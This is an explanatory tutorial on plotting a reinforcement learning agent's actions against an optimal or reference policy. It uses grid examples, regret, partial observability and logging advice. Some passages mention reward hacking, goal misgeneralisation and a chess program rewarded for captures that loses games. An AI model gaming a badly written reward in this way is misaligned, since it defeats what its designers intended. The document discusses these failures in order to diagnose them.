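# Plotting a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour against an ideal policy

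## Background: policies, trajectories and ideal behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a set of software tools. After each action it receives a number as its reward, but it isn't told which action was right, and the consequences that matter may come many actions later. The *Introduction* to the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the subject's two most distinguishing features.

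A reinforcement learning agent learns its own way of acting, so its designers may not know what it has learned. One way to find out is to record the agent's actions and plot each one beside the action an ideal policy would have taken in the same situation. This requires exact definitions of "situation", "policy" and "ideal", and a very small example is enough to define them.

### A grid of six cells

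Take a grid with two rows and three columns.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A: exit, reward 2 | B | C: exit, reward 10 |
| Bottom | D: start | E | F |

The agent starts in D and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. If it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it was. Entering A gives a reward of 2 and entering C gives a reward of 10, and either one ends the run. Every other move gives no reward.

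The state is a full description of the situation, which in this grid is the agent's cell. The textbook's chapter on the formal setting, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, requires the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. What the agent receives is called an observation, and it can contain less information than the state. For example, if a sensor reports only the row, D, E and F give the same reading, and an agent that always responds to the same reading with the same action has no good option. "Right" leaves it stuck against the wall in F, and "up" takes it straight into the small exit. The same agent could do perfectly well with a sensor that reported the cell. So when an agent is compared with an ideal policy, it matters whether the ideal policy has more information than the agent.

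A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For this grid, the policy could be a table with four rows, one for each cell in which the agent has a choice. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network.

One run might go right to E, up to B and right to C. The recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory:

D, right, 0, E, up, 0, B, right, 10.

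The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the return of this run is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. An agent that went up from D at once would have collected 2.

Training pushes the agent towards a high expected return, which can mean passing up the next reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) compares this to sacrificing a queen to win a chess game. How patient the agent should be depends on the discount factor γ. From D, going right is worth 10γ² and going up is worth 2, so the two are equal when γ is about 0.45. Below that, the quick exit up is the right choice. An observer therefore needs to know γ to tell whether an agent that goes up has made a mistake.

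### Computing the ideal

Two quantities define ideal behaviour. V*(s) is the best expected return that any policy can get from state s. Q*(s,a) is the best expected return after taking action a in s, with perfect play from then on. In the grid, where each move has one certain result,

Q*(s,a) = r + γ V*(s′),

where r is the reward for the move and s′ is the cell it leads to. (Where moves have uncertain results, the right-hand side becomes an average over them.) V*(s) is then the largest of the Q* values in s. An exit has V* = 0, since nothing follows it. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and any policy that picks only actions with the largest Q* is optimal.

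There is an apparent circle here, because the value of each cell depends on the values of its neighbours. Value iteration gets round it by starting from a guess, zero everywhere, and recomputing each cell from the current guesses for the cells around it:

new V(s) = the largest, over all actions, of r + γ × old V(s′).

One pass through all the cells is a sweep. With γ = 0.9 the sweeps run as follows.

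| Sweep | B | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first sweep, only the cells beside an exit gain any value, and D gets its 2 from A. In the second, E gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 from B or F. The large exit first affects D in the third sweep, when going right from D becomes worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The fourth sweep changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. Someone who stopped after the first sweep and used those values to choose the best move in D would wrongly conclude that an ideal agent leaves by the small exit.

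On larger problems the values gradually approach their limits, and programs stop once the largest change in a sweep falls below a small threshold. According to *Dynamic Programming*, the textbook's next chapter, the method converges to an optimal policy for any finite problem with discounting.

Here are the resulting Q* values for the two cells an optimal agent always passes through.

| Cell | Up | Right | Down | Left |
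|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |

In D, "down" and "left" run into the wall and waste a step, which reduces the return far less than taking the wrong exit. In E, "up" and "right" are both optimal, so a plot that marks either as a deviation is wrong. In general, a problem has a unique V* and Q* but can have many optimal policies.

An optimal policy can also look different from the ideal play most people would draw by hand. *Dynamic Programming* solves the case of a gambler who bets on coin flips, with a 40% chance of heads, until reaching 100 dollars or going broke. It plots one of a family of equally good policies, in which the gambler stakes everything at 50 dollars but not at 51.

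V* can also differ from a state's value under the agent's own policy, because the agent may make mistakes later. In the five-by-five grid example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the best cell has a value of 8.8 under a random policy and 24.4 under an optimal one.

Exact solutions of this kind are rare outside small problems because they require known dynamics, a state that captures everything relevant, and enough computing power. Backgammon meets the first two conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that the fastest computers of its day would have needed thousands of years to solve it. Most comparisons therefore use something less than an exact solution. From here on, a reference policy is whatever someone compares the agent with, whether an optimal policy, a solver, an expert, or an earlier policy that people trust. In language-model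 training, the same term means the starting model that training keeps the new model close to, and that model is not intended as an ideal.

### What a rising return leaves open

Training is usually plotted as a learning curve. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) uses the common definition, in which the return of each episode (one complete run) is plotted against the total number of steps the agent has taken in the environment. A rising curve means that the agent is collecting more reward, but the curve alone does not show that the agent has learned the task.

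Two agents in the grid can have nearly the same expected return but make different mistakes. Suppose the first pushes against the left wall half the time when it is in D, the second goes up into the small exit on 12% of its runs, and both otherwise play perfectly. Their expected returns are 7.36 and 7.37, so they would be indistinguishable on any realistic learning curve. Yet the first always reaches the large exit, a little late, while the second sometimes misses it. This difference would matter if the large exit stood for delivering a medicine.

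In large systems too, a policy can keep changing after its training curve has flattened. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which trained agents to drive in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, carefully chose which saved version of a policy to evaluate, because earlier work had found subtle but meaningful differences in driving between versions saved after training had converged.

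An agent can also earn high returns while making terrible decisions in states it rarely visits. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, played with exceptional skill, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that it might play very badly in positions that never come up against experts, possibly a large fraction of all positions. Such errors barely affect the average return, but they matter more if the agent starts to meet those positions more often.

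A rising reward curve also leaves open whether the agent has learned a policy, in the sense of something that carries over to new cases, because an agent that merely fitted its training problems would produce one too. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained language-model agents on decision problems that a solver had already solved. In tests on other problems, which are better evidence of learning than the reward curve, the trained agent improved on new instances of the three problem families used in training and on eight families it had never seen.

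### Three questions

A comparison with an ideal can address three different questions, and a good answer to one may be no answer to the others.

Describing an agent's behaviour means stating which actions it takes, in which states, and how often. This requires many runs, because a pattern may be invisible in any single choice. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of all queries. Each choice is defensible on its own, but playing the song that often is absurd. They propose quantifying such patterns with a behaviour measure, a function that assigns each policy a number for how strongly it shows the pattern. In the grid, this could be the probability of going up from D. Describing a reference's behaviour alongside the agent's shows where the two differ.

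The per-step regret, V*(s) − Q*(s,a), is the value an agent loses by choosing action a in state s. In D, pushing against the wall loses 8.1 − 7.29 = 0.81, while taking the small exit loses 8.1 − 2 = 6.1. Counting departures from the ideal ignores this difference. The wall-pusher departs from optimal play in D half the time and the other agent only 12% of the time, so the wall-pusher looks about four times worse by count. Measured by regret, the two agents are about equal, as they were when measured by return.

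An agent's trajectories may not show which goal it has learned. Suppose that the large exit is green and sits in the top right corner throughout training. One agent has learned to head for green and another to head for the top right corner. Their trajectories can match step for step, with zero regret for both, and plotting them on the training grid won't distinguish the agents. If the two exits swap places and keep their colours, the agents go different ways from D. If the designers wanted the green exit, the agent that learned to head for the corner now navigates competently to the wrong exit, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

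The ideal policy does not settle this third question either, because it is ideal only for the reward as written. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since the program might find a way to take them even at the cost of losing the game. An optimal policy computed from that reward would have the same fault, so an agent's agreement with it on every move would not show that the agent was doing what the designers wanted.

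Research on these questions is lopsided. Rachum and colleagues pooled the categories of three surveys of explanation methods and counted 192 papers on explaining whole policies, 105 on explaining single actions, and three on explaining what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Place in explainable reinforcement learning

Plotting an agent's behaviour against an ideal policy is a form of explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make agents' decisions understandable to people. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them first by what they explain: 176 explain the policy, 90 a single action and only 13 a sequence of interactions, which is what a trajectory records. Saulières attributes the neglect of sequences to the influence of methods for classifiers, which explain either one decision or the whole model. Ten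 works analyse policies visually, and two compare one policy with another. The closest method to a comparison with an ideal policy comes from a separate field, automated planning. It debugs a plan by searching for states whose value under the current plan differs from their value under the optimal one.

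## Choosing the ideal policy to compare with

In the six-cell grid, the reference was an exact optimum for the agent's own task, so every gap between the two was an error in the agent's behaviour. Most problems are too large to solve exactly, so the experimenter has to choose a substitute. A bad choice can make a good agent look flawed or a badly trained one look perfect.

### From exact solvers to earlier policies

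The strongest reference is an exact solution, from dynamic programming or from a game solver (a program that works out the result of perfect play). The rules in the program must match the agent's environment, and the computation needed grows quickly with the size of the problem. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, measured game-playing agents against solvers. Their Connect Four solver takes less than a tenth of a second for most positions. Hex on a 7×7 board has about 10²² positions, and its solver can take most of a minute for a single one. They tested on 3,000 Connect Four positions but only 445 Hex positions. They had no practical solver for Othello or 9×9 Go, so they played their agents against an existing program. That comparison cannot show how far either side is from perfect play.

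Researchers can also build a task around a known answer. Boige and colleagues generate synthetic games by choosing the value of the starting position first, then assigning values to later positions so that the best move always preserves the current position's value. This gives every position a known value with almost no computation. If an exact reference is wrong, perhaps because someone mistyped a rule, the agent's disagreements with it cluster in the states that the rule affects.

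Engineers have a similar tool for machines whose equations of motion they know. Suppose a cart's position x changes by exactly the push u at each step, and each step adds a penalty of x² + u² for being off-centre and pushing hard. Optimal control theory gives the best push as −0.618x, which a laptop can compute almost instantly. But if the motor delivers only 80% of the commanded push, the best command is −0.677x, and an agent trained on the real cart should learn something close to that. Plotted against the textbook controller, the agent appears to push about 10% too hard at every position. Such a regular deviation suggests that an equation behind the reference policy is wrong.

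In games too large to solve, people mostly use a game-playing search engine as the reference. Chess has perfect references only for endgames. These are tablebases, which store the result of every position with few enough pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used six-piece tablebases to grade human players, and reports that seven-piece tablebases need over a hundred terabytes of storage. Engines handle any position, but mostly without a guarantee that the move they choose is optimal.

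An engine can also be weaker than the agent. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the engine Stockfish. Grading AlphaZero's moves with that version of Stockfish would have marked some of its best ones as errors. An engine's evaluations also change between versions. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) uses Stockfish 14 to analyse a game between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, and the newer version rates one of Stockfish 8's rook moves as a blunder.

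Even very strong engines misjudge some positions. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a chess position with a forced mate in two that the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, misjudges on its own, although the engine's search finds the mate in under a millisecond. It also cites work in which the Go program KataGo played a worse move after a position was changed in ways that didn't affect the best move. On a plot, an engine's false alarms often look like mistakes with no lasting effect. The agent plays the supposed error, and the engine's evaluation returns to its earlier level a few moves later.

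Human experts, such as clinicians, can supply a reference where no program can. The comparison assumes that they are good at the task, have the same goal as the reward measures, and have the same information as the agent. Their time is expensive, and they often disagree, so relying on one expert makes the ideal look more definite than it is. If the agent is better than the experts, its returns may be highest on the runs where it departs from them most.

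An earlier trusted policy is the easiest reference to obtain, since it already exists. Using it assumes that the policy was good, including in the states that the new agent now visits. Improvements and regressions both appear as disagreement, so the agreement rate can fall while an improving agent's return rises. A stronger model can also serve as the reference. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) had no optimal policy for their coding agents, so they used a stronger language model instead. Their estimates still ranked five harnesses (the prompts, tools and control programs through which a model works) in the order of their measured accuracy.

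### Reward, discount, transitions and actions

If the ideal policy is the optimal one for the training reward, it reproduces any error in that reward, as with the chess program rewarded for taking pieces. Suppose someone typed 20 instead of 2 for the small exit in the grid. The reference policy then goes straight up from D, and so does a well-trained agent, so the plot shows perfect agreement even though both policies lead to the wrong exit.

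The opposite error is a reference whose reward differs from the agent's. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and graded their moves with a perfect solver. Training rewarded only the result of the game, while the solver also ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones. In one game, three of the first four moves count as wrong. The opening move turned a won game into a lost one. Of the other two, one made the loss quicker and the other made the win slower, but neither changed who was winning. A solver that returns only the outcome, like the one for Hex, would have accepted both. Over 60 games the agent matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, and some of the remaining 21.5% must be similarly harmless.

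Training can also include terms that people forget to count as reward. For example, language-model training often penalizes the agent for straying from its starting model. Mu and colleagues include this penalty when they compute an exact optimum. The optimal policy is then random, with each action's probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's long-run value after subtracting future penalties and τ sets the size of the penalty. If two actions start out equally likely, their values differ by 1 and τ = 1, the ideal policy picks the lower-valued action 27% of the time. Under a reference policy that ignored the penalty, all of those choices would be errors.

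The discount can cause the same problem. In the grid, an agent correctly trained with γ = 0.4 would appear to make mistakes on every run if compared with a reference solved with γ = 0.9. A step limit has a similar effect. Suppose runs end after three moves, and the large exit is three moves from D. An agent that wastes one move on the wall should then go up, because it can no longer reach the large exit. Under a reference solved without the step limit, going up would incur a penalty of 6.1. Disagreements that concentrate near the end of runs, or where the agent chooses between a small early reward and a larger late one, are a reason to check the discount and the horizon.

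The ideal policy also depends on the transition model, which gives the probability of each result of an action. Suppose that moving right from B fails 30% of the time and slides the agent left into the small exit. Moving right is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, while the long way round through E and F is still worth 8.1. At B, the best policy therefore takes the detour even though the large exit is adjacent. If the reference is solved without the slip, moving right is valued at 10 and each detour counts as a loss of 1.9, so the agent looks too cautious, but only at B.

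The reference must also choose from the same actions as the agent. Mu and colleagues solved small web tasks exactly under six harnesses, some of which let the agent make two clicks in a single decision. Allowing two clicks raised the best achievable return slightly. An agent limited to one click would disagree with such a reference wherever two clicks were best, and training could not fix that. An action that the reference often takes and the agent never takes is a sign of this mismatch.

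### Information the agent lacks

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the wrong one gives −10. The agent can first read a sign that shows which door is right, for a reward of −1. The agent cannot see the prize, but the reference policy uses the full state, which includes the prize's position, so it opens the right door immediately and gets 10.

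An agent that reads the sign and then opens the right door earns 9, while an agent that guesses earns 0 on average. Both agree with the reference on half their steps. The first agent disagrees with it when reading the sign and agrees when opening the door. The guesser takes only one step and picks the right door half the time.

The fair comparison is with the best policy that uses only the agent's own observations. Here, an agent following that policy reads the sign and then opens the door named on it.

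| Agent | Average return | Agreement with the reference that sees the prize | Agreement with the fair reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign | 9 | 50% | 100% |
| Guesses | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, split the gap to a full-information optimum into two parts. Irreducible regret is the loss that missing information forces on every policy, and excess regret is any further loss. Only excess regret counts against the agent. The careful agent and the guesser both have an irreducible regret of 1, but the careful agent's excess regret is 0 and the guesser's is 9. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes a similar split for agents that cannot tell which of several game levels they are in.

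Without the sign, guessing would be the best available policy, and the whole gap of 10 would be irreducible. If the prize is behind the left door with probability p, opening that door at once is worth 20p − 10, which exceeds the 9 from reading the sign first when p is above 95%. Computing the fair reference therefore requires knowing how often each hidden situation occurs and what the agent can remember, since an agent that immediately forgets the sign gains nothing by reading it.

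A full-information reference can be fair even when some information is hidden from the agent. Meng and colleagues prove that irreducible regret is zero exactly when a single action is optimal in every state that fits what the agent has observed (ignoring states of zero probability). For example, hiding the colour of the carpet behind the doors does not make the reference unfair, because the colour does not affect which action is best.

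If the ideal policy uses information the agent lacks, measuring agreement with it can rank a worse agent above a better one. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a room with several doors. The first door needs a code and always gives a reward of 1. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2, but the agent can't tell which is which. With four doors, an agent that has learned the code should always use it, for a return of 1, because guessing among the other three gives −0.67 on average. An ideal policy that knows which door gives 2 never opens the first one. The best agent therefore agrees with it 0% of the time, while an agent that guesses agrees a third of the time.

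An agent that imitates such a reference also becomes the guesser. Weihs and colleagues show that a perfect imitator learns the average of the expert's actions over all the states that look the same to the imitator. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* that an expert that observes the full state never demonstrates how to gather information. In the maze example in *IGDrivSim* (2024), for instance, the expert always knows where the goal is, so it never explores. A good agent plotted against such an expert seems to waste steps on looking, asking or waiting.

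An ideal policy that knows the future is the extreme case. *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (2023) discusses clairvoyant controllers, which act on future information. Such a controller would start steering into a gust of wind before it came. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), the expert that knows which patients will arrive almost never rejects a high-priority one, whereas an expert without that knowledge rejects the most. Plotting a hospital's agent against the first expert would make many rejections look avoidable, even though nobody could have avoided them without knowing who would arrive.

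The fair reference is usually harder to compute than the unfair one because it has to plan over the probabilities of hidden states. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) uses a compromise when training language-model agents. It considers policies within a fixed distance of an expert without extra information and picks the one closest to an expert with it. This keeps some of the better-informed expert's skill while limiting how much the policy depends on facts the agent cannot know.

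### Why agreement does not identify the reward

An agent can agree perfectly with an exact and fair reference without having learned to pursue the reward behind it, because different rewards can have the same optimal policy. In the grid with γ = 0.9, the large exit could be worth 3 or 1,000 and the small exit 2 or −50, and the best moves in every cell would stay the same.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, calls this problem partial identifiability. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which rewards remain possible when an observer knows every optimal action in every state. Pick any number ψ(s) for each state, and treat it as the best return available from there. Then choose rewards R so that the average of

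R(s,a,s′) + γψ(s′)

over the possible next states s′ equals ψ(s) for each optimal action and is smaller for every other action. All rewards of this form have the same optimal actions as the original, and no others do.

If ψ is zero everywhere, optimal moves must earn 0 on average and all other moves must earn less. One such reward for the grid is the negative of the per-step regret: 0 for going right from D, −0.81 for pushing against the wall and −6.1 for taking the small exit. This reward doesn't mark any exit as the goal, but an agent trained on it to perfection would choose from the same best moves.

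The optimal actions also don't show how bad the alternatives are. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in a problem with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. In the grid, the two imperfect agents, the wall-pusher and the one that sometimes takes the small exit, had almost equal returns. If the small exit were worth −50, the optimal policy would stay the same, but the agent that sometimes takes it would earn only 1.13.

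An agent's mistakes can narrow down which policy is ideal. Skalse and Abate show that if the agent's action probabilities follow a known formula that favours better actions, those probabilities determine the ranking of all policies in that environment. But this requires the right formula. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they find that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

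It would be a mistake, too, to carry the inferred reward over to a new environment.

 

Suppose an action leads to a clean room or a dirty one with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the clean room and 0 for the dirty one has the same average as a reward of 5 for either, so we can't distinguish the two rewards from behaviour. If the probability of a clean room rises to 90%, the averages become 9 and 5. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, rewards that fitted the same behaviour can be as far apart as their distance measure allows. The same is true after a change of discount in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Distinguishing goals therefore requires new environments where the best actions differ between the goals.

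### Checks before trusting a reference

Most of these faults are easier to find in the reference itself than in a finished comparison.

- **Watch the reference act.** Agreement cannot reveal a wrong reward, but a person watching the reference head for the wrong exit can.
- **Compare its predicted return with its actual return.** Run it in the agent's own environment, with the agent's actions and step limit. In the slippery grid, a reference that predicts 10 from B would average 7.6. If the agent reliably earns more than the reference, the reference is not optimal there.
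- **Look for information that the agent lacks.** Group the states that look the same to the agent, memory included, and see whether the reference acts differently within a group. For large problems, Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary policy to reproduce the expert's actions from the agent's observations. Where it fails, the expert is probably using something that the agent cannot see.
- **Give a search engine more time.** Run it again with ten times the search budget, and with a different engine if there is one. Verdicts that change should not count against the agent.
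- **Vary the discount and the reward slightly.** If the reference's action in a state flips within the range that the designers consider reasonable, a disagreement in that state is not yet evidence of a mistake.

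## Recording runs and plotting states, actions and rewards

Comparing an agent with a reference policy requires a detailed record of what the agent did, and some of that information can't be recovered after the run. A video, for example, doesn't show the probabilities of the actions the agent didn't take.

### What to log

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a small teaching tool that is a good model for recording runs. An agent learns to cross a five-by-five grid, and the program writes one row per step. Each row holds the state, the agent's value estimates for all four actions before it chose, the action with the highest estimate, the action it took, whether that action was chosen at random to explore, the reward, the next state, and whether the run ended. Larger systems need a few more columns.

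| Record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| True state and the agent's observation | A sensible response to missing information looks like a mistake |
| Probability of every action | A near tie looks like a firm preference |
| Action chosen, and whether it was random exploration | Deliberate random moves count as errors |
| Action carried out | A slip or a weak motor looks like a choice |
| Each component of the reward | A bonus and a penalty can cancel out in the total |
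| The agent's estimate of the state's value | A loss that the agent expected looks the same as one that it didn't |
| Random seed and policy version | Nobody can rerun the episode |
| Reason the run ended | Success, failure and running out of time look alike |

The reward column should hold the reward that the agent trained on, which may differ from the score. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) studied deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action from screen images, on Atari games. In the submarine game Seaquest, an enemy is worth at least 20 points and a rescued diver at least 50, but training capped every reward at 1, so rescuing a diver earned the agent no more than shooting an enemy. The agent shot enemies and never collected more than two divers, which is less surprising given the capped rewards than given the game's score.

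The reason a run ended matters because the return does not always show it. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes an agent trained to collect four items in a fixed order. Each correct item gives 0.5, a wrong one kills the agent and gives −0.25, each step costs 0.0001, and the run stops after 525 steps. An agent that collects the first item and then dies on a wrong one gets about 0.25, which is higher than the return of about −0.05 for an agent that survives until time runs out without collecting anything.

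If the agent and the reference start from the same seed, they face the same starting layout. But if the policy and the environment draw from one stream of random numbers, a policy that samples its actions uses up numbers the environment would otherwise have used, and the environment's random events soon differ between the two runs. Giving the policy and the environment separate streams prevents this.

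### Sampled and most-probable actions

Most policies give action probabilities, so the agent can either sample from them or always take the most probable action. Jaunet and colleagues' agent samples during training, to explore, and takes the most probable action afterwards.

An agent can look perfect if it always takes its most probable action, but not if it samples its actions. Suppose an agent's policy in cell D of the six-cell grid assigns 55% probability to going right and 45% to going up, and is optimal in every other cell. If the agent always takes its most probable action, it goes right from D every time, agrees with the optimal policy on every step and earns 8.1. If it samples, it takes the small exit on 45% of its runs and earns 5.36 on average.

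Sampling can also be the better option. Suppose the agent whose sensor reports only its row goes right 60% of the time and up 40% in the bottom row, and always goes right in the top row. It earns 5.28 on average with sampling, but gets stuck in F and earns nothing without it.

The plots should use the setting the agent will have when deployed, and the returns should come from the same runs as the plots. If the agent samples its actions, a map with one arrow per state leaves out much of its behaviour.

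### Matching rewards to actions

Programs number rewards differently. Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020), in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, store each step as a state, action, reward and next state, and give the reward the same number as the action that earned it. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the reward the next number because it arrives with the next state. Reading a log using the wrong convention shifts every reward by one row.

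| Row | State | Action | Reward, matched correctly | Reward, one row late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | right | 0 | none |
| 1 | E | up | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | right | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | C | run over | none | 10 |

In the last column, the reward seems to come one step after the move that earned it. If the plotting program also drops row 3 because it has no action, the run's only reward disappears. In longer runs, the error can match a reward with the wrong action. For example, if a car hits a cone and brakes on the next step, the penalty for the hit appears beside the braking.

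A short test for this is to set a large penalty for bumping into a wall, run the agent, and check that the penalty appears in the rows where the agent tried to move but its position did not change.

Even when the rows match, a reward can come later than the action that caused it. Jaunet and colleagues give the example of a car that crashes because of actions well before the last one. These delays usually vary, whereas a numbering error shifts every reward by the same amount. Video frame numbers can also differ from decision numbers. Jaunet and colleagues trained with a frame skip of four, so each decision covers four frames and frame 400 belongs to decision 100.

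### Time strips

The simplest display stacks several rows over a shared time axis. Here is a run in the grid where the agent wastes its first move by bumping into the left wall.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | D | D | E | B |
| Agent's action | left | right | up | right |
| Optimal actions in that state | right | right | up or right | right |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

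Each optimal action is for the cell the agent was actually in at that step. A common mistake is to plot the reference policy's own run instead. If the optimal run is right, up, right and the agent's run is left, right, up, right, the two differ at each of the first three steps and then the optimal run ends, so one wasted move would look like constant error.

Line plots suit positions, speeds and motor forces, but actions chosen from a fixed list are better shown as coloured blocks. Software often codes up, right, down and left as 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a line would make a switch from up to left look three times as large as a switch from up to right.

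Deshpande and colleagues' tool, Vizarel, draws states, actions and rewards as aligned plots and shows a picture of the environment at whichever moment the user points to. It can also plot each component of the reward separately. This helps if, for example, a walking robot's total reward rises because it uses less energy but also makes less progress.

Strips of actions can also show how agents differ when their returns are not comparable. *ReLVis* (Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill, which requires backing up a neighbouring hill to gain momentum. One agent received a reward only for reaching the goal and another received a reward for height, so their returns measured different things. The action plots showed that the first agent began by pushing as hard as it could away from the goal, while the second pushed mostly towards it.

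### Maps of actions, visits and disagreements

If the states have a natural layout, such as cells on a grid, a map can show them all at once. An arrow in each cell shows the action, and colour can show its value. Where several actions are optimal, the reference policy's map should show all of them.

Jueng's experiments show how much a true reference adds to such a map. The grid gives a reward of 10 at the goal, −10 at each of two pits, and −0.1 for each step. When Jueng changed the pits' reward to 5, the agent headed for a pit in all ten training runs. The optimal policy for the changed reward still goes to the goal, which is worth 6.38 from the start, against about 4.0 for the pit. The agent didn't learn this policy because it kept falling into the nearer pit during training, which ended the episode before it could find the goal. Jueng at first mistook this for reward hacking, in which an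 agent exploits a badly written reward.

With a pit reward of 20, the agent again ended in a pit every time, but this time the optimal policy did too. The agent's own arrows lead to a pit in both cases, so you need the optimal arrows beside them to see that the first agent needed to explore more and the second needed a better reward.

Most maps leave out part of the state. In Racetrack, a standard test problem, a car drives on a grid and can accelerate by one unit in any of eight directions or keep its velocity. Groß, Klauck and colleagues, in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, draw a coloured drop in each cell that points in the direction of the chosen acceleration. But the state also includes the car's velocity, and each map covers only one. A map for a stationary car can look faultless even if the car crashes at speed under the same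 policy, so the user has to select other velocities too.

Colours can also mislead. The rewards in this version of Racetrack lie between −100 and 100, and so must the true Q-values, but some of the networks produced estimates below −1,500. Groß and colleagues cut the values off at −100 and 100 by default, which gives −120 and −1,500 the same colour. Without the cut, the scale stretches so far that 80 and 95 look almost identical. One solution is to give impossible values a separate colour.

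Stacking the maps of several policies can show what changed during training. On one track, Groß and colleagues compared the final policy with a version saved after 70% of the training episodes. In several places, the earlier policy moved a stationary car towards the goal, while the final one left it standing still.

A visit map counts how often the agent was in each state. A disagreement map shows the share of those visits on which the agent's action was not acceptable under the reference. The two maps should be shown together, because a cell with one visit and one disagreement has a 100% disagreement rate and appears brighter than a cell with 1,000 visits and 120 disagreements. Cells with very few visits should be grey, and cells with none should not have the colour that means "no disagreement".

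Visit maps also help explain errors. When Jueng compared the agent's preferred actions with the optimal ones, the few remaining disagreements were in cells far from the start that the agent had rarely visited. A single run can make a cell bright, because an agent that pushes against a wall for 500 steps adds 500 visits to that cell. Counting the runs that reach each cell, as well as the steps spent there, shows whether the visits came from many runs or only a few.

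### Paths and scatter plots for continuous control

For a machine such as a cart or a pendulum, a useful plot has position on one axis and velocity on the other, so each run is a curve. We can compare an agent with an optimal controller by starting both from the same states and drawing both curves.

If the axes show only position, as in a map of a room, the curve doesn't show timing. Two robots can follow the same line at very different speeds, and dots at equal time intervals make the difference visible. Plotting angles can also create false jumps. A pendulum at 179° is only 2° away from one at −179°, but when the pendulum passes between these angles, the line crosses the whole width of the plot.

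Small early differences can also lead the two runs into different states, after which a growing gap between the curves no longer shows where the agent went wrong. A scatter plot avoids this by comparing the agent's action in each state it visited with the action the controller would have taken there. The controller's action goes on the horizontal axis and the agent's on the vertical axis, so the two agree at points on the diagonal.

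The shape of the cloud of points often suggests why the agent differs from the controller. For the cart with the weak motor and its textbook controller, a well-trained agent's points lie on a straight line with a slope of about 1.1. A line parallel to the diagonal would mean a constant bias, and a line that goes flat at both ends would mean the agent's motor has a lower limit than the controller's.

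A correlation coefficient summarises such a plot poorly, because an agent that always pushes half as hard as the controller still has a correlation of 1 with it. If left and right are equally good ways round an obstacle, the agent may steer left where the controller steers right, so points far from the diagonal are not always errors.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose an obstacle one metre wide stands in a robot's way. On half of its runs, the robot passes two metres to the left of the obstacle's centre, and on the other half, two metres to the right. Every run is safe, but the mean path goes through the middle of the obstacle. The mean steering angle is misleading in the same way, because the left and right turns cancel and the average is straight ahead.

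Adding a standard deviation band does not help, because the band covers everything from two metres left to two metres right, including the obstacle. Comparing the mean path with a reference is even more misleading. If the reference always passes on the left, the mean path is two metres away from it, although half of the runs match it exactly and the other half may be just as good.

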